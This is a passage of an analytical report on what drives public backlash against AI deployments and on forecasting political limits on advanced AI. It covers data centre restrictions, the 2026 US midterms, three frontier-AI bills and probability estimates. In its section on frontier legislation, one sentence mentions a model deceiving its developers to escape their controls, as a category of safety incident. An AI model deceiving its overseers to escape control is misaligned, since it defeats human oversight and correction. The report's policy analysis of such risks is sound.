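The EU directive provides an even closer comparison. Germany and Portugal faced the same law, the same predicted filters and the same vote, yet Munich had a mass march and almost nobody marched in Lisbon. The moral question was also the same, so local organisation is the most likely explanation. Comparing AI art before and after mid-2022 gives much weaker evidence, because the technology itself changed from a curiosity into a free tool anyone could use.

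### Combining the predictors

Pi and colleagues found that in the 43 disputes they studied, one factor couldn't make up for the lack of another. A strong coalition, for example, didn't substitute for an enforceable law. This suggests requiring several conditions at once instead of adding up scores, so the rules below predict a loud episode only if every condition holds.

| Rule | Right out of 23 | Episodes it gets wrong |
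|---|---|---|
| The public can see the loss, and the losers are organised (both at least medium) | 19 | AI music, scripts, game performers, early data centres |
| The losers can trace the loss, and already have an organisation able to impose a cost | 16 | EU filters, News Feed, ranked timelines, feeds for minors, artists' pictures, both later data centre episodes |
| As above, but a public body open to them will also do | 20 | News Feed, ranked timelines, early data centres |
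| As above, but a website run by the responsible company, where the losers already gather, will also do | 20 | Content ID, emotional contagion, early data centres |

A public body is a council, court or legislature that has to answer the people affected. Including public bodies accounts for neighbours, parents, illustrators and the opponents of Article 13, none of whom started with a union. The third rule summarises the record best. Under it, backlash requires someone who can trace a loss to the deployment and who has a group or place through which to act. The second condition accounts for nearly all of the rule's fit, because no quiet episode in the table had such a group or place but lacked a noticed loss.

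Adding a shared website to the theory's conditions lets it explain the protests over News Feed and ranked timelines, where protesting took one click. But the theory then wrongly predicts organised action over Content ID and the contagion study, so it fits the cases no better overall.

An episode outside the table makes the shared website look more useful. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the height of the #Keep4o campaign and attributed the anger partly to reliance on the model for work and partly to emotional attachment. The users noticed their loss and had no union, permit hearing or vote. The 20-out-of-23 rule would have wrongly predicted no organised campaign.

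OpenAI could back down easily because it still had the old model, and none of the five predictors measures how easily an institution can back down. Pi and colleagues describe four disputes that ended within a year, including those over the British exam algorithm and a chatbot run by an eating disorders charity. In each, the harm was immediate and the institution had a cheap alternative. A visible coalition also opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, but the authorities had already paid for the system and kept defending it. How hard it is to back down helps explain why companies readily drop an AI advertisement but not the model that made it.

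### Data centres with and without protest

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) provides a better test because its inventory of 2,191 projects includes ones that nobody opposed. Miklian matched the projects with 603 local restrictions, 534 of them from 2026, in 445 counties. Counties with a recorded project adopted restrictions more often than those without one (27% versus 10%), as any theory based on loss would predict. But 256 of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions had no project on record, so officials often acted before there was a specific loss to notice.

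Miklian also compared counties with and without local news coverage of the project by the month it was announced. Residents had already taken action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and 9 of the 96 without it. But over the next five months, the two groups adopted restrictions at almost the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). Visibility may therefore help start protests without making restrictions more likely. Reporters also go where people are already angry, so the protests may have led to the coverage.

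His findings on construction give reason not to read too much into protest. Among projects in counties that restricted data centres within six months of the announcement, work had started on 17 of the 71 where the sources recorded earlier opposition, but on only 1 of the 39 where they recorded none. This may be partly because residents often organise after a developer has applied for a permit, when a pause on new applications comes too late. Across all 110 projects, early restrictions were associated with a 7.9 percentage point lower chance that work had started, after allowing for size and announcement date. The margin of error includes zero, and 86 of the projects date only from 2026.

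Miklian's results support including public bodies in the rule and weaken the case for requiring that people notice a loss. But they cover only one technology in one country, where local governments have unusually strong control over land.

### What choosing known cases does to the result

The six cases were already known for public backlash or the lack of it before anyone scored them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, a paper on comparative politics, criticises explaining revolutions by studying only revolutions. *Putting Social Movements in their Place* similarly argues that research on protest tends to pick successful struggles and so exaggerates how common they are.

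The study behind that book shows how large the exaggeration can be. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam reports that he and Hilary Boudet followed 20 American communities facing risky energy projects. Only one produced a movement, and 24 of the 28 protests took place there. Nearly a third of the communities came to welcome the projects. *To Act or Not to Act*, another analysis of 20 such communities, counts movements in ten, so the number also depends on how much activity a researcher requires before calling it a movement. Large samples can have this problem too. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) covers 649 energy projects that met resistance and finds that over a quarter were cancelled, suspended or delayed, but it can't be used to estimate how often projects meet resistance.

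The table includes ten quiet episodes, a far smaller share than in the real world, so a rule's alarms would be right less often in practice than in the table. The best rule caught 11 of the 13 loud episodes and raised one false alarm among the ten quiet ones, so 11 of its 12 alarms were right. If only 50 of every 1,000 deployments met organised action, the same error rates would produce about 42 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about three alarms in ten would be right.

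Choosing cases by outcome is less of a problem when testing whether a condition is necessary for backlash. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* notes that researchers running such tests often should select cases this way, because one case of backlash without the condition is enough to refute the claim. All seven episodes at level 4 had an organisation or a public body able to act, which is consistent with that condition being necessary for backlash against a whole use of a technology. It is not necessary for backlash against a single product, since McDonald's withdrew its Christmas advertisement after mockery alone.

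Testing many predictors on so few cases is a separate problem. Episodes from one case share companies, laws and campaigners, so the 23 rows may amount to little more than six independent tests of five theories. A rule no better than a coin toss would get all six right once in 64 tries on average. Twelve such rules, the number in the table of single predictors, would have about a 17% chance (1 − (63/64)^12) of producing at least one perfect record if their results were independent. The combined rules make this worse because they were developed after the misses were known. *Insights and Pitfalls* warns about "complexification based on extreme cases", in which researchers build elaborate explanations from unusual events. Adding public bodies to explain data centres is open to that criticism, though Miklian's separate data weaken it.

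The hardest objection to answer is that the cases were scored after the event, because anyone who knows that illustrators sued will find it easy to call them organised. The fall from 22 to 15 under the stricter definition shows how much this can matter. A fairer test would give raters only descriptions written before the first protest, with the outcome removed. Until someone does that, the exact totals deserve little trust. The theories' failures are more certain, because no plausible rescoring would make data centres a threat to human identity or put game performers at the centre of public attention.

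### Older technologies

*Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, examines nine disputes from the past 600 years, over coffee, the printing of the Qur'an, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, refrigeration, recorded sound, genetically modified crops and genetically modified salmon. Juma told The Conversation, in *When people become innovation’s greatest threats*, that people resist losing income, identity, worldview or power, and don't oppose a technology merely because it is new. In his account, resistance grows when a few people seem likely to gain while many bear the risk, or when the harm comes at once and the benefits later.

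On this account, loss of identity is one kind of loss among several, which explains why data centres can provoke as much anger as image generators. *Book Review* (2016), a discussion of Juma's book, highlights his use of status quo bias and loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we welcome an equal gain. These biases would help to explain why people marched to defend a freedom they already had but not for translation jobs that never appeared.

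Juma also argues that objections about morals, health or safety often have an unacknowledged economic motive. According to TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*, the ice industry's alarm at mechanical refrigeration set off debates about the safety of refrigerated food. The AI cases support this only partly. Record companies accused Udio of theft and then licensed their music to it, but nobody's income was at stake when people objected to an AI-completed Keith Haring painting. Juma's nine cases also have the same selection problem, because all of them are disputes. They show what opponents had in common, but not how many technologies spread without opposition.

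In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied all 9,674 English and Welsh parishes for which they had data, including the 86% that had no riots during the Captain Swing unrest of 1830–1832. Farm workers burned property and smashed threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded threshing machine and 26.1% of those with one.

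Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to unrest. Those parishes had been no more or less restless in earlier decades. By this method, each extra machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Part of the gap probably comes from poor records, since advertisements mentioned machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them.

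Even so, nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. The effect of machines on riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where workers could more easily find another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these two patterns as suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on parts of the sample.

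The five predictors don't account for whether people can leave. Amazon's displaced editors and would-be translators could turn to other work. People who live beside a proposed data centre would have to move house to escape it, and screenwriters who left television would have given up careers they had spent years building.

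## Forecasting political limits on advanced AI

Most disputes over AI concern a single use or project, such as voice cloning or a large data center near a town. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their likely successors, has thousands of uses, and outsiders rarely see how companies develop it. Forecasting limits on it involves asking how public dislike leads to a law, a contract term or a refused permit.

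Political limits usually come about in five steps. People come to dislike something, it gets attention, some of them organise, they find an institution with the power to decide, and that institution makes a rule.

### From dislike to a rule

Concern about AI is more common in the United States than in most other countries. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still about that level, at 50%, in 2025. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025, the median share was 34%, and South Korea's was 16%.

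Many Europeans want rules for AI. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, with those of 76 people who research or build AI. In the public group, 90% found training on copyrighted work without explicit consent unacceptable, compared with 64% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either figure.

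Few people rank AI among their top concerns. In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3% of American voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Comparable European figures are scarce.

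Opposition to AI has become more organised on both sides of the Atlantic, from hundreds of American groups fighting data centres to the November protests in 16 European countries. In the United States, it also has money to spend on elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Groups that want AI companies restrained spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The industry could spend much more, since its main network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing in 2025.

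Americans can take a complaint to many places, including zoning boards, local ballots, elected attorneys general and 50 state legislatures. Europeans can object to a building in much the same way, but decisions about AI models mostly belong to EU institutions that few voters follow. The EU still regulated these models, even though nobody had marched for such rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Since August 2025 the act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

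### How far AI decided the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. It calls AI "a newly prominent issue" on which candidates from both parties campaigned, citing job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

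Analysts disagree about how many votes AI influenced. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, concluded that voters had punished the president's party for supporting them.

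Much of the disagreement comes from how pollsters phrase their questions. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in October 3% had named them as the top issue. A voter who can choose only one issue will probably choose the cost of living, even if a rising electricity bill is part of the reason, whereas voters in the exit poll could call every issue major. Both figures can be right, and neither shows how many votes the issue changed.

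There is little evidence on whether opposition to data centres switches votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats whose advertisements focused on data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. These Democrats may also have been running in harder races.

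The defeats of AI's supporters in Congress are weaker evidence of a backlash than they seem. The day after the vote, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 "AI boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost. But Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale of support for data centres, while Democrats averaged 1.97, so any election that removes many Republicans will also remove many supporters of data centres. It would be more useful to know whether equally vulnerable Republicans with sceptical records kept their seats.

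Campaign groups' records have the same problem. Two anti-industry groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but such groups usually choose opponents who are already in trouble. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, for a South Carolina Senate seat that a Democrat won in a very good year for the party.

The local ballots give clearer results because voters could decide on data centres without abandoning their party. The side favouring restrictions nearly always won, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed.

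The elections' larger effect may come from who now holds office. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Politicians also act on what they think voters want. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. This is unusual for a subject that 1% of them voted on, and it suggests a crackdown would carry little political risk.

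### Three bills in Congress

Before the elections, Congress had many AI bills but had held no floor votes on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed a proposed kill switch, a safety bill and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), none of which had a date for a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

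*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
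|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before each release | Models must meet government standards before release |
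| Limits on development itself | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues read it as letting the regulator forbid fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so a law signed in March 2027 would take full effect in September 2028.

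Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 55 Democrats would need at least five Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. The main obstacle is therefore getting Donald Trump's signature.

The Trump administration has become less hostile to rules on advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing scheme as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. Pressure for these changes came largely from officials worried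 about security.

### Visible products and invisible training

Legislators have moved fastest on uses of AI that ordinary people can see. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Megan Garcia campaigned for the law after her teenage son died by suicide following long conversations with one of these chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

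Rules that address visible harms also seem harder to repeal. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it left state rules on companion chatbots alone but could have overridden several laws about developers of the most capable models. Legislators apparently judged that parents would notice the loss of a chatbot law, but that few people would miss a law on risk reports.

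Few members of the public asked for laws on the most capable AI models, yet California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover the companies that train them. Both followed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift in later state bills from liability towards transparency. These bills would require developers to publish how they assess dangers and protect their models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks.

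Public attention made little difference to these laws, and companies found them fairly easy to accept, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts. The details were also open to bargaining that few voters would follow. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. The draft's definition of a safety incident also left out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape their controls, which the state laws include. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make blocking a dangerous release even harder.

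Rules on frontier training so far make companies test, report and publish, and none caps the size of a training run. The tightest limit may come indirectly, from people who object to data centres because of noise and bills. After the elections, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to Hashim's article on the results. But a company short of computers might limit its customers' use before it cut back on training. Developers can also move to other sites, though a long national moratorium would be harder to avoid.

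### Protests for a pause and companies' own warnings

Campaigners have also called for a halt to training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but AI companies did not pause. In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. An October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence drew more than 100,000 signatures.

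More people have joined protests against AI since then. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* lists protests in India, Britain and France, and cases of students booing graduation speakers for mentioning AI. In Amsterdam, activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, so it is hard to say what rule would satisfy them.

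Many more people support slowing AI down than campaign for it. In a December poll run by the newsletter Transformer, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Olson would have expected this gap, because a pause would benefit everyone whether or not they marched for it. People who fear a future catastrophe also have no land, contract or copyright to defend, because frontier training takes nothing from an identifiable group today.

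One explanation for the alarm is that AI companies encourage it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press exaggerates a small incident, public figures condemn a group of outsiders, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the scare. On this view, the condemned outsider in the AI panic is an imagined machine, and a chief executive who says a product could end civilisation also advertises its power.

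Persily and Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that executives' warnings about job losses had made people more anxious. But the people who oppose local data centres mostly mention water, energy and costs, which executives don't dwell on. If the warnings are a marketing strategy, they have hurt the industry, which now faces local bans and the toughest federal bills yet. The theory that companies gain from fear is hard to refute, because its supporters can count both strict and weak rules as proof. Even if companies do gain, the warnings may be true, and executives may simply believe them. An experiment could show people the same warning attributed to a chief executive, an independent scientist or an unnamed source, and compare how worried they become.

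### Nuclear power and modified crops

The effect of opposition to nuclear power depended heavily on whether opponents had a formal way to object. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. France had large protests, but its centralised state kept building plants. American opponents could use licensing hearings, courts and state governments to delay plants and make them more expensive. Austrian voters rejected a finished plant at Zwentendorf by 50.5% to 49.5% in 1978, and it never opened.

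The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is the closest parallel to a fight over a powerful AI model. Federal rules required an evacuation plan before the plant could run at full power. In 1983 the county government decided that no plan could work and refused to take part. The power company agreed in 1989 to close the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion, without running it commercially. Regulators had designed the licence to ensure safety, but it also gave opponents a way to block the plant. The MONITOR Act's approval step could give opponents of an AI model a similar way to block it.

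Accidents contributed less to the decline of American nuclear power than people often assume. Utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and costs had risen. The accident made the decline much harder to reverse. An AI disaster would probably do the most damage if the industry were already losing money or supporters.

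Companies and governments both limited genetically modified crops in Europe. Trust in food regulators was low after Britain admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" could probably infect people. The supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and rivals followed. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban growing them. Americans also disliked modified food, but they had no comparable break in trust, and fewer of their shops were willing to stop selling it.

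Limits on research are a closer parallel to limits on training runs than either example. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. As with AI, experts' own warnings alarmed the public. Two years later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents heard evidence, and in 1977 the council let the work resume under safety rules. Federal bills to regulate the research failed. Cambridge could act because the laboratories were in the city, whereas a city could halt a training run only by refusing to allow the building or its power supply.

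### Published forecasts and how they did

People who write about AI politics rarely put a number on their predictions, so only a few can be scored.

In September 2026, senators told Stanciuc that none of the three bills would advance. None had become law by early December, but this was an easy forecast because most bills fail. Days before the elections, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that political attacks on data centres were failing with voters. Judging by the results of the Democrats who ran television advertisements making these attacks, the operatives were right about advertisements, but they were wrong about ballot measures. This fits the rest of the record, which shows that a position can be a weak argument for a candidate and still win easily when people vote on it directly.

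*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. That number looks too high, since Dublin's national march against data centres in November drew about 2,000, though a few weeks of the year remain. The scenario also puts the share of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem at 20% by October 2027. The closest comparable figure from October 2026 was NBC's 3% for data centres, so attention would have to grow about sevenfold in a year.

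Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, in the first few months of 2027. A reasonable estimate of the probability is about 15%. The new majority wants to act, but a coalition has to agree on one of three quite different bills, find Republican votes and persuade the president. A numerical forecast can be evaluated with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a 15% forecast would score 0.02 if the bill fails and 0.72 if it passes.

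### Three deployments to the end of 2028

The six cases suggest that backlash is more likely when people can trace a loss to the deployment and have an organisation or public body through which to act. These conditions differ for office agents, care robots and frontier training. The probabilities below are rough judgements, kept low because most deployments never meet organised opposition.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Probability |
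|---|---|
| A strike by at least 1,000 American office workers with AI as a main issue | 35% |
| An American law that limits how far private employers may replace office staff with AI, beyond requiring notice | 10% |
| An organised campaign against robots in particular care homes in the United States or Europe | 30% |
| A law in an American state or EU country that stops care homes counting robots towards required human staffing | 20% |
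| An American federal law that requires outside testing of the most capable models before release | 45% |
| An American government order that caps or delays a training run | 10% |

**Agents doing office work.** A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Translators' losses stayed quiet for the same reason, and this gap is more than 50 times the shortfall that Frey estimated for them. A graduate who gets no interviews has no union and can't tell whether software, interest rates or a cautious manager is responsible.

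Disappointed graduates and their parents could still make a difference because they are numerous and they vote. Politicians could take up their cause, as state attorneys general did for parents. Mamo found that young union members in Michigan were afraid of training for careers that AI might eliminate, but he said nobody had a strong set of policies to offer them. He also thought it would be hard to prove which layoffs AI had caused. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to say on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason, but these notices don't cover people who were never hired.

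The strike estimate would rise to perhaps 60% if a large bank, insurer or government agency with a unionised workforce announced that AI agents would do its clerical work. The legal estimate would rise if unemployment among graduates climbed quickly and executives kept crediting AI for their savings. Both estimates would fall if white-collar hiring recovered. European workers are better placed to win contract terms. German works councils, for example, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff.

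When a care home uses a robot, families can see it and know how to complain to the owner and the inspector. Moral objection is also likely to be strong. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of EU citizens said robots should be banned from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. No ban followed, partly because few care homes used robots. In 2025, Illinois did prohibit AI software from providing therapy, with support from the state's social workers.

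Staff shortages make backlash less likely. A machine that helps a carer lift a resident at night may do work that nobody was available to do, so it resembles Shazam more than a screenwriting tool. A serious dispute is more likely when an owner cuts staff and cites the robots as the reason, so a rule about counting human hours seems more plausible than a ban. A filmed injury or death could double both estimates within weeks. Cheap robots that only fetch and carry would lower them.

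**Frontier training runs.** The chance that both chambers pass a suitable law on pre-release testing by the end of 2028 is perhaps 70%. If they do, the chance that a president signs it or Congress overrides a veto is perhaps 65%. The overall chance of enactment is therefore about 45%.

A limit on training itself requires more steps. Suppose there is a 45% chance of such a law, a 35% chance that it also includes a power over the pace of development, and then a 20% chance that the regulator uses that power before the end of 2028. The combined probability is about 3% (0.45 × 0.35 × 0.20). The last figure is low because of delays like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months. An emergency order after a serious incident, or a security agency's intervention, could come much faster and probably adds about 7 percentage points.

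The estimate for a cap or delay depends mostly on events that opinion surveys cannot predict. It would rise sharply if investigators traced deaths or a major blackout to a particular company's model, because people would have a loss and someone to blame for it. It would also rise if a developer asked for limits that also applied to its rivals. Progress by Chinese developers could raise or lower it, since some legislators would see a reason to race and others a reason to negotiate. A recession that the public blamed on AI would probably raise the chances of the office-work laws more than the chances of limits on training.
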